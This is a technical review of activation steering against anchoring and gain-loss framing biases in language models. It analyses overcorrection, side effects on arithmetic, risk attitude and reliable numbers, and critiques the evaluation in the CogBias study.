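# Overcorrection and collateral damage from steering away cognitive biases in language models

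## Anchoring, framing and how steering vectors are used against them

Large language models show some cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement. In anchoring, an irrelevant number in a prompt can shift a model's estimate. In framing, a change of wording from "saved" to "lost" can change which of two options it picks. One way to reduce such a bias without retraining the model is to find a direction in its activations that is associated with the bias, called a steering vector, and subtract it while the model runs.

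Steering can reduce the bias, at least on the prompts where researchers measure it. It may also reverse the bias, make the model worse at arithmetic, change how often it gambles, or cause it to ignore numbers it should use. Few experiments have checked for these effects in models steered against anchoring or framing, so much of the evidence comes from vectors built for other traits or from prompts that ask a model to be less biased.

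### Anchoring

Anchoring occurs when a number in a question pulls a later estimate toward it. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes the best-known demonstration. Subjects watched a wheel of fortune produce a number between 0 and 100. They first said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 in the group that got a 10 and 45 in the group that got a 65. Paying subjects for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

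Psychologists measure the strength of the effect with an anchoring index, which is the difference between the two median estimates divided by the difference between the two anchors. For the wheel experiment, the index is 20/55, or about 0.36. It would be 0 if the anchors made no difference and 1 if the estimates differed by as much as the anchors did.

The test for language models follows the same two steps. In *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025) asked models "How many fjords are there in Norway?" together with "Is it higher or lower than 2500?", then repeated the first question and recorded the number given. Some of their other prompts open with an unrelated remark, such as that a slot machine stopped on 114, before asking for the weight of a pelican. The eleven models showed clear anchoring on between 22% and about 61% of the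 questions. The lowest share was for a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers.

The pull is a bias only when the number carries no information about the answer. The wheel had no bearing on the United Nations, and the subjects had watched it spin. If the number had come from an almanac, moving towards it would have been sensible. A good estimator should use an informative number, meaning one that is real evidence about the answer.

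### Gain-loss framing and risk attitude

In gain-loss framing, people's choices between the same outcomes depend on whether the wording presents them as gains or losses. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked 152 people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One programme would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Of these people, 72% chose the sure option. Another 155 people read the same problem described in terms of deaths. Under the first programme, 400 people would die for certain. Under the second, there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the sure option.

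The framing gap is the share of answers that choose the sure option under gain wording minus the share that choose it under loss wording. Here it is 72 − 22 = 50 percentage points. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) calculates the same gap for language models and uses 0.50 as the human baseline.

Tversky and Kahneman explain this with prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each additional life counts for slightly less than the one before. Saving 600 people then seems less than three times as good as saving 200, so a one-in-three chance of saving 600 looks worse than saving 200 for certain. Similarly, 600 deaths seem less than one and a half times as bad as 400, so a two-in-three chance of 600 deaths looks better than 400 certain deaths.

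Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) wrote scenarios with the same structure for language models in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*. In one, a storm threatens 600 units of municipal equipment. The safe option loses 400 units for certain, while the risky one has a one-in-three chance of losing nothing and otherwise loses everything. The model answers with a single letter. A second version describes the same outcomes in terms of equipment kept. When the six models were given only the scenario, their framing gaps ranged from 27 percentage points (Gemini 2.5 Flash) to 79 (Llama 4 Maverick, which chose the safe option 84% of the time under gain wording and 5% under loss wording).

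Risk attitude, by contrast, is how readily a model takes a gamble over a sure outcome of equal expected value, regardless of how the choice is worded. A common measure is the certainty equivalent, the sure sum that someone would accept in place of a gamble. A coin toss for $100 has an expected value of $50. Under the definition in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Yan and Griffiths, 2025), someone whose certainty equivalent for that toss is $40 is risk-averse, someone whose certainty equivalent is $60 is risk-seeking, and someone whose certainty equivalent is exactly $50 is risk-neutral.

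The framing gap measures the difference between how often a model takes the safe option under gain wording and under loss wording, not how high either rate is. GPT-4.1, which Chandramouli and Gernand also tested, took the safe option in 100% of gain-worded runs and 38% of loss-worded ones. A correction could close the gap by bringing both rates to 100%, 38% or 69%. But a model corrected to 100% would never gamble, while one corrected to 38% would gamble most of the time. Expected value doesn't settle which rate is right, because both options keep 200 units on average when the odds are exactly one in three.

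### How a steering vector is made

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of several thousand numbers. The list passes through a stack of layers, 80 of them in Llama-3.3-70B. Each layer brings in information from earlier tokens, does further computation, and adds its output to the list. This running total, which later layers read, is called the residual stream, and the numbers in it at any point are called activations. Training fixes the model's weights, but the model computes its activations anew for every prompt, so researchers can change the activations during a run without changing the weights.

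The list can be treated as a vector h, which is a point in a space of several thousand dimensions. Steering is based on the hypothesis that some behavioural traits correspond to directions in this space. The usual method for finding and using a direction is as follows.

1. Write many pairs of prompts that match except for the bias cue. For anchoring, one prompt might ask about fjords after mentioning 2500, and its partner might ask the same question with no number.
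2. Run the unaltered model on all the prompts and record h at a given layer, often at the last token of the prompt.
3. Average the activations of each group and take the difference: v = (mean of h with the cue) − (mean of h without it). This v is the steering vector. It points from the average unbiased prompt to the average biased one.
4. While the model answers new prompts, replace h at that layer with h′ = h − αv. The multiplier α is the steering strength.
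5. Try several layers and values of α, and keep the combination that works best.

The prompts that supply the vector, or on which researchers settle the layer and the strength, are its derivation benchmark.

The recipe grew out of a simpler one. According to *From Weights to Activations* (2026), Turner and colleagues in 2023 took the difference between contrasting prompts such as "Love" and "Hate", and Rimsky and colleagues in 2024 made the vectors more robust by averaging such differences over many examples. Averaging removes what varies from pair to pair, such as the topic, but keeps any difference that all the pairs share. If every biased prompt contains a number and no control prompt does, v may encode the presence of a number as well as its misleading effect on the estimate. Careful pairing reduces this problem. In *CogBias* (2026), Huang, Zhang and colleagues built vectors against several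 families of bias from pairs in which both prompts contain a passage of reasoning advice, which recommends a mental shortcut in one prompt and warns against it in the other.

Suppose activations have just two numbers, and they average (3, 1) for prompts with the cue and (1, 1) for prompts without it, so v = (2, 0). With α = 0.5, the edit subtracts 1 from only the first number. It changes (2.5, 4) to (1.5, 4). It also changes (0.2, 4), from a prompt that hardly expressed the bias, to (−0.8, 4).

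Projecting the direction out is a different operation, which removes from each activation exactly as much of v as it contains. The result is h′ = h − (h·u)u, where u is v scaled to length 1 and h·u is the amount of h that lies along it. Both activations in the example become (0, 4). Projection has no strength parameter, and it cannot push an activation past zero along v. But zero may not be the unbiased value, since the control prompts in the example averaged 1.

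Studies write the same steering operation with different signs. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) gives the general form as adding αd, where d is the vector and α is its multiplier, while *Auditing Framing-Sensitive Behavioral Instability in Large Language Models for Mental Health Interactions* (2026) subtracts αd to change how models respond to people in distress. Values of α cannot be compared directly across studies because the vectors differ in length. Zhu and colleagues scaled theirs to length 1 and used multipliers from −900 to +900, whereas the *CogBias* search ran from 0 to 3.

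### Overcorrection and collateral damage

Overcorrection reverses the targeted bias, so the model's answers still depend on something that should not matter. An overcorrected model moves its estimate away from an irrelevant number, or prefers the gamble when the options are worded as gains and the sure thing when they are worded as losses.

To see this, a researcher needs a signed measure of bias, which is positive when answers shift in the same direction as people's and negative when they shift in the opposite direction. An unsigned measure gives only the size of the shift. The figures below are invented and use the fjord question with anchors of 500 and 2,500.

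| | Median answer after 500 | Median answer after 2,500 | Signed index | Unsigned index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before steering | 1,000 | 1,600 | +0.30 | 0.30 |
| After steering | 1,300 | 900 | −0.20 | 0.20 |

Steering has replaced the original bias with a reversed one two-thirds as large, but the unsigned index records this as removing a third of the bias. Huang, Bie and colleagues take the absolute value of their index because a few questions gave negative results. That is reasonable for measuring how strongly anchors disturb a model, but unsuitable for judging a correction. A plain count of biased answers also doesn't record the direction of the bias.

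*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) reports both signed and unsigned scores. The models pick from n ordered options, and the signed score is s = k(μ_T − μ_C)/(n − 1), where μ_T and μ_C are the average option chosen with and without the bias cue, and k is +1 or −1, set so that a positive s matches the human direction. Seven unsteered models averaged +0.163 for anchoring and −0.336 for framing. Without the signs, framing would look like the stronger human-like bias. Averaging signed scores can hide bias, however, because a model that scores +0.3 on half the items and −0.3 on the other half averages zero. A sound evaluation therefore checks the sign for each item and also reports the size.

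Collateral damage is an unwanted change in behaviour that the intervention did not target. With anchoring and framing, three kinds are of most concern.

Steering against anchoring can also make a model worse at arithmetic and estimation. The edit applies to every prompt, including multiplication problems and questions with no anchor, and later layers may use the same direction for ordinary work with numbers. An anchoring index will not reveal this loss because it measures only how far answers shift with the anchor. A model that answered 1,000 to every question would score zero, the same as a model that estimated accurately and ignored the anchor.

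Steering can also change the model's attitude to risk. A vector meant to close the framing gap may do so by making the model cautious under both wordings, or reckless under both, as in the GPT-4.1 example. A user who wanted only consistent advice would then also get more cautious or riskier advice.

The last is neglect of informative numbers. A model that has become less responsive to random numbers, such as those from a slot machine, may also have become less responsive to laboratory results and price lists. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) tests ways of asking for an answer rather than steering, but its design can separate the two effects. It presents the same number once as the output of an unrelated random-number generator and once as a figure from a reliable reference source, with a separate anchoring index for each. A vector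 that worked as intended would lower the index for the random number and leave the index for the reliable one roughly unchanged. A model that ignores every number in its prompt would also pass a test that contains only random numbers.

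## What subtracting a fixed vector can and cannot do to a bias

A toy model simple enough to work through by hand predicts several of these side effects. In it, a language model computes its answer as a weighted sum of its activations. Real language models do more than that, but the toy model shows what subtracting a fixed vector would do if steering worked exactly as the basic recipe assumes. The numbers in the worked examples are invented unless a source is given.

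Take a choice between a gamble and a sure thing. Let h be the activations at the steered layer, r a list of weights (the readout) and b a constant, so that r·h + b gives the log-odds of the gamble. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the probability of gambling divided by the probability of not gambling. A value of 0 means 50%, +1 means 73% and −1 means 27%. Steering replaces h with h − αv, so the log-odds become

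r·(h − αv) + b = (r·h + b) − α(r·v).

The last term does not contain h, so in the toy model subtracting the vector shifts the log-odds by the same amount on every prompt, however strongly that prompt triggers the bias.

### A smaller framing gap with the same framing effect

Suppose a language model's log-odds of choosing the gamble are −1 under gain wording and +1 under loss wording. It then gambles 27% of the time under gain wording and 73% under loss wording, a framing gap of 46 percentage points. Subtracting a vector with r·v = 0.6 at strength α = 5 shifts both log-odds by −3, to −4 and −2, which lowers the gambling rates to 1.8% and 11.9%.

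Steering has lowered the language model's average rate of gambling from 50% to 7%, but the log-odds under the two wordings still differ by 2, so the odds of gambling are still about 7.4 times as high under loss wording. The framing gap has fallen from 46 points to 10 because the model now rarely gambles under either wording. Someone who measured only the gap would conclude that steering had removed more than three-quarters of the bias.

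The gap shrinks because the same change in log-odds moves a probability less when it is near 0% or 100%. Raising the log-odds from 0 to 1 adds 23 points to the gambling rate, while raising them from −4 to −3 adds only 3. A shift of +3 would therefore shrink the gap just as much, by making the model reckless under both wordings. No constant shift can reverse the gap, though, because the wording with the higher log-odds always keeps the higher probability. If steering reverses the gap, the vector must have shifted the log-odds by different amounts under the two wordings.

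In the toy model, a constant shift of 5.1 towards the safe option would raise Llama 4 Maverick's safe-option rate in Chandramouli and Gernand's test from 84% to 99.9% in one frame and from 5% to 90% in the other. The framing gap would fall from 79 points to 10, but this could be misleading because Maverick would almost never gamble.

There is some evidence that steering works like a constant shift, though none of it comes from steering against framing. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, steered Llama-3.1-8B towards and away from five personas, such as a psychopath or a moral nihilist. They also put up to 128 example answers in the prompt, and measured how likely the model was to answer yes-or-no questions as the persona would. In their formula, steering and the examples each add a separate amount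 to the log-odds of such an answer. The formula's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit correlated at 0.98 with the model's behaviour. In a framing problem, the wording would replace the examples. It would shift the log-odds one way or the other, and steering would add the same amount under either wording. However, the formula describes averages over many questions better than single answers, and it becomes inaccurate at large steering strengths.

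Dong and colleagues looked at a different decision, whether a model should act or hold back. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, borrowed two measures from signal detection theory. Sensitivity, d′, is how well a model tells the cases that call for a "yes" from those that don't, and the criterion, c, is how much evidence it needs before it says "yes". If H is the share of correct "yes" answers in the first group and F the share of false alarms in the second, then

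d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½[z(H) + z(F)],

where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. Steering five models towards acting lowered the criterion in all five. Mistral-24B, for example, went from calling a software tool in 37% of cases to 55%, and its accuracy fell by 3 points. It would be too quick to conclude from this experiment that steering leaves sensitivity alone, since the selection rule allowed only strengths that kept d′ within 25% of its original value. A later comparison is more telling. On 19 of 20 pairings of a model with a benchmark, adding a constant to the score of one answer word did as well as steering. That is what one would expect if the vector mostly moves the level.

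A vector that mainly shifts the level can also change sensitivity. *FearCaut-Qwen* (Zhou, 2026) added a direction associated with fear to a model that grades earthquake-damaged buildings from photographs. The share of unsafe buildings that the model flagged rose from 27% to 76%. The reported figures imply that it also wrongly flagged 10 of the other 28 buildings, up from none. The criterion fell by 1.515, and d′ fell by 0.493 from 1.521. The size of the loss in sensitivity is uncertain because the test had only 65 buildings and the starting d′ depends on a statistical correction for the absence of false alarms.

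### Correcting an anchored answer without weakening the anchor

For anchoring, treat the estimate as a compromise between the number in the prompt and the prior, which is the answer the model would have given without it:

estimate = (1 − w) × prior + w × number.

With a prior of 100, a weight w of 0.3 and anchors of 200 and 0, the estimates are 130 and 70. The anchoring index is 60/200 = 0.3, the same as w.

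Suppose the benchmark used to derive the vector contains only high anchors, and every answer on it is 30 too high. A vector that lowers all estimates by 30 corrects every one of those answers. But it also lowers the low-anchor estimate from 70 to 40, which doubles its error, and lowers the answer to a question with no anchor from 100 to 70. The two anchored estimates are still 60 apart, so the index is still 0.3. The average error across the two anchors is also still 30.

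To weaken the anchor itself, an intervention has to reduce w. Cutting w from 0.3 to 0.1 gives estimates of 110 and 90, which narrows the gap between them from 60 to 20. This does reduce anchoring, but it becomes a problem if the intervention cuts the weight of every number in the prompt.

A reliable number deserves some weight. If the prior and the number are independent, unbiased estimates of the same quantity, the weight with the smallest expected squared error is

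w* = variance of the prior / (variance of the prior + variance of the number).

When the prior has three times the variance of the number, w* is 0.75. For a number from a slot machine, it is 0. If a reliable source gives 200, the right estimate is 175, but a language model whose weights on all numbers have been cut by two-thirds uses a weight of 0.25 and answers 125. The cut reduces the error for an irrelevant 200 by 20 but increases the error for a reliable 200 by 50. If irrelevant and reliable numbers are equally common, the mean squared error nearly triples. The uniform cut that minimises this error is only about 14%.

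That calculation assumes that the model was already weighting reliable numbers correctly, but it may not have been. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested this with prompts that stated what share of a set of texts AI had written and asked models to classify each text. Post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, took five of six model families from underusing the stated share to overusing it. If a model gives reliable numbers too much weight, moderately reducing that weight might even help.

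Subtracting a fixed amount from w can make it negative, which reverses the anchor's effect, whereas multiplying w by a factor between 0 and 1 cannot. For example, subtracting 0.4 from every weight lowers the irrelevant number's weight from 0.3 to −0.1, so the estimate becomes 90 after the high anchor and 110 after the low one. It also lowers the reliable number's weight from 0.75 to 0.35. The model would then overcorrect for irrelevant numbers and give reliable ones too little weight.

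Weights also differ from question to question. If w is 0.1 on one question and 0.5 on another, subtracting 0.3 leaves −0.2 and +0.2. Someone who chose the steering strength to make the average index zero would pick this setting.

### How a vector could change the weight of a number

In the toy model, a fixed vector cannot change w, because subtracting the same vector from two activations leaves their difference unchanged. Real language models have at least two mechanisms that could remove this limitation.

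One is attention, the part of each layer that brings in information from earlier tokens. It scores each earlier token by comparing a "query" from the current position with a "key" from that token. It then converts the scores into shares that add up to 1 and passes on a "value" from each token in proportion to its share. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) points out that a vector added to the residual stream alters queries, keys and values, as well as the output of the layer's other main component, the MLP. The vector could therefore lower the scores of number tokens. If w were the number's attention share, lowering its score by 1.35 would take an irrelevant number from 0.3 to 0.1 and a reliable one from 0.75 to 0.44. The reliable number would lose less than under a proportional cut, which would take it to 0.25, but the loss would still be large. Since attention shares cannot go below zero, lowering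 them could not by itself reverse the anchor's effect.

The best evidence on whether steering works this way comes from work on refusal, not anchoring. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) steered three small models to refuse or accept requests while keeping all attention shares as they were without steering. This reduced the steering effect by only 8.8% on average. Freezing the values that attention passes on reduced it by 64%, and much of that reduction came from a contribution whose direction was the same for every prompt. So refusal vectors seem to change what attention passes on far more than how it is distributed across tokens, which is closer to a shift in level than to a change in weights.

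Anchoring may differ, since information from a particular number has to reach the answer. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) traced how that information travels using multiple-choice questions, including one where the true answer was 27 days and the anchors were 15 and 49. The pathways varied with the model family and with instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. So a vector that weakens the anchor's effect in one model could easily fail to do so in another.

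The other mechanism is normalisation. Language models rescale their activations to a standard size before each step, so when αv makes the activations longer, the rescaling shrinks everything else in them. If αv is as long as h and perpendicular to it, the sum is 1.41 times as long as h, and every other component shrinks by 29%. The wording of the choice, an irrelevant anchor and a reliable price would all lose influence. This resembles the uniform cut in the worked example, although a cut of two-thirds would need an αv about 2.8 times as long as h.

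*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) proves that as the steering strength α grows, the output of a steered transformer language model comes to depend only on the vector, not the prompt. In that limit, the framing gap and the anchoring index are both zero because the model gives the same answer to every prompt.

### Why the edit spreads to other abilities

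The algebra that produced the shift in gambling applies to anything else the model reads from the same activations. For any readout r, subtracting αv changes the result by

−α(r·v) = −α|r||v|cos θ,

where |r| and |v| are the lengths of the two vectors and θ is the angle between them. The change is zero only when they are perpendicular. Any overlap spreads the edit, in proportion to the steering strength. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, start from the same quantity, and then weight the squared changes by how activations vary in ordinary text.

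If a readout with r·v = 0.1 determines whether the model gives the right answer to a sum or a tempting wrong one, subtracting the vector at α = 5 lowers the log-odds of the right answer by 0.5. The model still favours the right answer on a sum where the log-odds fall from 3 to 2.5, but it favours the wrong one where they fall from 0.4 to −0.1. This damage would show up first on problems the model could only just solve, so an easy arithmetic test could miss it.

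In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions are almost perpendicular. Llama 2-7B-Chat has 4,096 dimensions, so a typical cosine is about 1/64. With vectors of length 1 and α = 5, subtracting a random direction would shift a given readout by about 0.08. But a steering vector is not random, and any incidental difference it picked up from its prompts may be one the model uses for other purposes.

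If the arithmetic readout is known, one could remove the part of v that overlaps with it. This would protect arithmetic at that layer, at least in the toy model. The same method does not work for risk attitude, because the framing gap and the overall rate of gambling come from the same answers, and so from the same readout. A vector perpendicular to that readout would leave the gambling rate under both framings unchanged. Steering by a constant shift can therefore narrow the framing gap only by changing how often the model gambles. That change would be a side effect here, whereas Zhu and colleagues built their vectors to alter risk preferences.

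Steering also makes a model's predictions less accurate on average. Taimeskhanov and colleagues analysed a simplified language model that had learned its training data perfectly. For small α, its average prediction error, measured as cross-entropy, rose with α². No small change can improve a perfectly trained model's average, so any push makes it slightly worse, and the harm starts out small. They found the same U-shaped curve around α = 0 in real language models, using a million tokens of web text. In the simplified model, the shift in a readout is proportional to α, so doubling a weak steering strength doubles that shift and roughly quadruples the increase in average error. That is a reason to prefer mild corrections. However, average error is a poor guide to any particular skill, because a small average increase can hide a large one in arithmetic.

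### Where the toy model fails

Subtracting a vector that detects a bias might increase the bias. A vector detects a bias if biased and unbiased prompts score differently along it, but its effect on behaviour depends on r·v, which may have the opposite sign to that difference in scores. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (Torop, Masoomi and Dy, 2026) reports such cases in the outputs of individual attention heads (the parallel units that make up attention). In all three models studied, some vectors that detected a concept such as short-sightedness very well consistently suppressed it when added. Correcting the sign of such vectors improved an established steering method in 27 of 30 experiments, by 0.9% to 138%.

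The effect can also vary from prompt to prompt. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, steered Llama 2-7B-Chat on 36 sets of questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Steering was more reliable when the differences between the paired training prompts pointed in similar directions. When they point in many directions, their average may not describe any of them well, and one fixed shift is too crude a correction. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) sorted steering failures by type and found that in 30–90% of them the prompt's activation was already on the negative side of the vector. Subtracting a bias vector from such an activation moves it further in the negative direction.

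Steering can reverse a framing bias only if it shifts the log-odds unevenly across the two wordings. Suppose the log-odds of gambling start at −1 under gain wording and +1 under loss wording, and steering lowers them by 0.5 and 3.5, to −1.5 and −2.5. The model now gambles 18% of the time under gain wording and 8% under loss wording, so its framing bias is overcorrected and it is more cautious under either wording.

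Other ways of editing activations, such as projection, make the effect depend on the prompt by design. Suppose the average activation along a direction of length 1 is 2 under gain wording, 4 under loss wording and 3 under neutral wording. Each unit adds 1 to the log-odds of gambling, and everything else contributes −3. The log-odds are then −1 for gains and +1 for losses, as in the framing example, and 0 for neutral wording. Projection sets all three activations to zero, which leaves log-odds of −3 under every wording. The framing gap disappears, but the model gambles only 5% of the time.

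*SteeringSafety* (2025) describes affine ablation, a variant that sets the amount to a baseline instead of zero. If the baseline is the neutral 3, the gap closes and the gambling rate stays at 50%. The paper also describes conditional steering, which applies the edit only when a prompt's activations resemble a chosen pattern. An edit of −2 applied only to loss-worded prompts would close the gap at a gambling rate of 27%.

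| Edit (invented figures) | Gambles, gain wording | Gambles, loss wording | Framing gap (points) | Log-odds gap | Average gambling rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 73% | +46 | +2 | 50% |
| Constant shift of −3 | 2% | 12% | +10 | +2 | 7% |
| Uneven shift (−0.5 and −3.5) | 18% | 8% | −11 | −1 | 13% |
| Projection to zero | 5% | 5% | 0 | 0 | 5% |
| Reset to the neutral baseline | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 50% |
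| Shift of −2 on loss wording only | 27% | 27% | 0 | 0 | 27% |

The clean results in the last three rows depend on the wording's whole effect lying along one direction. Projection would leave any part of the effect that lies elsewhere, and it would erase any information about the stakes that the same direction carried. A gentler version in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) removes only a fraction a of the component along the direction, leaving 1 − a of it. Half remains at a = 0.5, but above a = 1 the sign flips and overcorrection becomes possible again.

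*RAPTOR* (2026) chooses the steering strength α separately for each prompt. It applies the smallest α that brings the output of a linear detector on the activations to a target, and it leaves prompts that already meet the target unchanged. If the detector measured the log-odds of gambling and the target corresponded to a 27% gambling rate, this rule would close the framing gap as conditional steering did. But it would also hold the gambling rate at 27% when the odds were excellent. To avoid this, the detector needs to measure the influence of the wording, not just a high willingness to gamble.

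### Measurements that separate the level from the sensitivity

Two gambling rates are enough to calculate the framing gap and the log-odds gap, and reporting both would expose the constant shift in the worked example. But they don't reveal whether the model still pays attention to what it stands to win or lose. To find out, researchers could vary the gamble from clearly worse than the sure thing to clearly better, and fit a curve for each wording:

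probability of gambling = σ(k(x − τ)).

Here σ is the function that turns log-odds into a probability, x is how much more the gamble is worth on average than the sure option, and k is the steepness of the curve. The crossing point τ is the value of x at which the model gambles half the time. Dong and colleagues fitted a curve of this form to 44 models, replacing x with a calculated score for how much an action would help.

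A constant shift moves τ by the same amount under both wordings, which is a change in risk attitude. A real reduction in the framing effect brings the two values of τ closer together, and an overcorrection reverses their order. If the model becomes less responsive to the payoffs, k falls. The steps in x should be small around zero, because the models that Dong and colleagues tested responded to whether an action helped but hardly to how much it helped.

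The rates also need to stay away from 0% and 100%, where small changes are hard to interpret. In the worked example, the log-odds gap is 2 before and after steering, yet d′ falls from 1.23 to 0.92 because it is calculated from the normal curve. *Represented but misread* reports 72 comparisons in which prompts raised the stated share of AI-written texts from 20% to 80%. The criterion did not move in 24 of them, because the model was already giving nearly every text the same answer. In the 14 comparisons where no condition was close to 0% or 100%, the criterion moved reliably every time, while d′ did so only three times.

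A preference for one answer word can look like a change in judgement. Dong and colleagues checked for this by reversing some of their questions, so that "no" meant acting. When they trained models to imitate steered copies of themselves, most of the resulting shift on the original yes-or-no test changed sign under the reversed wording, so the models had largely learned to prefer "yes". In framing tests where the model answers with a single letter, swapping the letters between the two options would guard against the same mistake.

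A test for anchoring should at minimum ask the same question with a low anchor, a high anchor and no anchor. If steering changes the answer given without an anchor, the level has changed, and if it changes the slope of the estimate against the anchor, w has changed. Adding Jhang's reliable-source condition would show whether the model also gives less weight to useful numbers, and adding questions with widely different true answers would show whether it is still estimating anything.

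## The CogBias experiment and its random-direction controls

The most direct evidence on steering against cognitive biases comes from *CogBias*. Huang and colleagues subtracted bias vectors from two large open-weight models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, and ran the steered models through 25 tests of general ability. They report that steering lowered bias scores by 26–32%, while Llama kept nearly all its ability. However, they measured Llama's bias reduction and its ability at very different steering strengths. When they replaced the learned vectors with random ones, bias scores fell by almost as much.

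### Four families of bias and a vector for each

The study sorts cognitive biases into four families and uses one existing dataset for each. Each family has its own vector, built from one pair of reasoning-advice passages.

| Family | What the model does | Advice in the biased prompt | Advice in its partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement | Estimates how likely an outcome is, in steps of 10% | Similar past cases are often a reliable guide | Similar past cases are not a reliable guide |
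| Information processing | Picks the better of two AI answers | Vivid events feel more frequent than they are | Ease of recall does not reliably reflect frequency |
| Social | Answers questions about people in short scenes | Demographic details often help explain behaviour | Demographic details do not reliably predict behaviour |
| Response | Answers multiple-choice opinion questions | Options listed first may deserve closer attention | Order is not a reliable sign of quality |

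The judgement vector is the most relevant of the four to anchoring and framing, because both are among the 30 biases in the judgement dataset. But it was not made specifically for either one. The advice behind it concerns past cases, not the irrelevant numbers involved in anchoring or the gains and losses involved in framing, and the steering results pool all 30 biases. The researchers tested each setting on 100 samples per family, or about three per bias if the samples were spread evenly.

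Some of the behaviour counted as bias in the judgement family may also be sensible use of evidence. In one item, a marketing manager estimates whether a planned line of eco-friendly cleaning products will succeed. The version with the bias cue adds that another company recently launched a similar line and gained 25% in market share. That evidence is weak but relevant, and a careful forecaster might raise the estimate a little. A vector that stops the model from responding to it could be making the model ignore precedents.

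The information-processing vector is supposed to reduce a preference for whichever answer comes first. This family tests that bias with a task from *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, in which Koo, Lee and colleagues had language models grade pairs of AI answers. But the vector's advice is about vivid memories, and its "biased" passage even warns that vivid events seem more common than they really are. The difference between these two passages is unlikely to capture order bias, yet this vector lowered the bias score about as much as the others did.

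The matched passages replaced a simpler design, in which only one prompt of each pair contained a debiasing instruction. A linear classifier trained on the model's activations could tell those prompts apart more than 99% of the time, even at the first layer, where the model has done almost no processing. Huang and colleagues concluded that the classifier was detecting the instruction, not the bias. With the matched passages, accuracy still averaged 97.8%, which they take as evidence that the models represent the biases themselves. But accuracy for the judgement family averaged 99.8% across the layers, so it must have been high in the early layers too. By the same reasoning, this suggests the classifier was still recognising the wording of the advice.

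### Bias fell at one strength and ability held at another

The researchers scaled each vector to length 1 and subtracted it at every token position in one layer. They tried 31 values of α from 0 to 3, at layers 5, 10 and 15 in Llama and layers 0, 5 and 10 in Qwen. The main reductions they reported came from the best of these settings.

The steering strengths were chosen again for the 25 ability tests, with the requirement that the model keep at least half of its question-answering accuracy. The layers stayed the same, but the strength was lower in all eight cases.

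| Vector | Model | α for the headline result | α in the ability tests | Fall in bias score at the lower α | Mean change on 25 tests (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement | Llama | 2.6 | 0.1 | 0.062 | +0.07 |
| Judgement | Qwen | 3.0 | 2.2 | 0.135 | −18.96 |
| Information processing | Llama | 3.0 | 0.1 | 0.047 | +0.26 |
| Information processing | Qwen | 3.0 | 1.8 | 0.128 | −10.80 |
| Social | Llama | 1.7 | 0.1 | 0.087 | −0.85 |
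| Social | Qwen | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.143 | −0.34 |
| Response | Llama | 1.6 | 0.1 | 0.071 | 0.00 |
| Response | Qwen | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.151 | −1.06 |

Llama's headline bias reductions of 26–30% came at steering strengths between 1.6 and 3.0. Its ability tests used a strength of 0.1, which is 16 to 30 times weaker and lowered the bias score by only 5–9%. The study reports no ability results for Llama at the headline strengths. The abstract nevertheless presents the 26–32% reduction as leaving Llama's ability almost intact.

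Stronger steering can lower a model's test scores. At α = 2.2, Qwen's judgement vector lowered the average score on the 25 tests by 19 points and the score on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, by 50.5 points. The bias score fell by 0.135 at this strength. The headline reduction required α = 3.0, which probably did even more damage.

The results for Qwen's social and response vectors are much better. At α = 0.1, they lowered the bias scores by about 0.15 and the ability test scores by about a point or less. This was the best trade-off in the study, although neither vector targets anchoring or framing.

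Huang and colleagues explain the contrast by suggesting that judgement and information-processing biases are deeper than social and response biases. They compare the first two to automatic human thinking and the other two to habits that a person can override. The ability tests can't support this explanation, because Qwen's judgement and information-processing vectors were applied at layer 0 with α around 2, while its social and response vectors were applied at layer 10 with α = 0.1. The damage may have come from the strength or the layer. Testing this would require applying the judgement vector at low strength and the social vector at high strength. A random vector at the same layer and strength would also show whether the damage had anything to do with judgement.

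The 25 tests include GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic problems. GSM8K is not among the five tests that changed most in either model, so its average change across the four vectors is at most 2.25 points for Llama and 19.06 for Qwen. The limit for Llama is reassuring, but only at α = 0.1. The limit for Qwen is too high to be very informative, because small changes under the weaker vectors could hide a large loss under the judgement vector in the average.

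Several of the other tests were not working properly even before steering. Unsteered Llama scored 0.5% on WinoGrande and 3% on PIQA, although both tests have two options per question and guessing would give about 50%. Both models scored 0% on QuALITY, a reading test, so steering could not have lowered their scores, yet the paper lists it among the tests least sensitive to steering.

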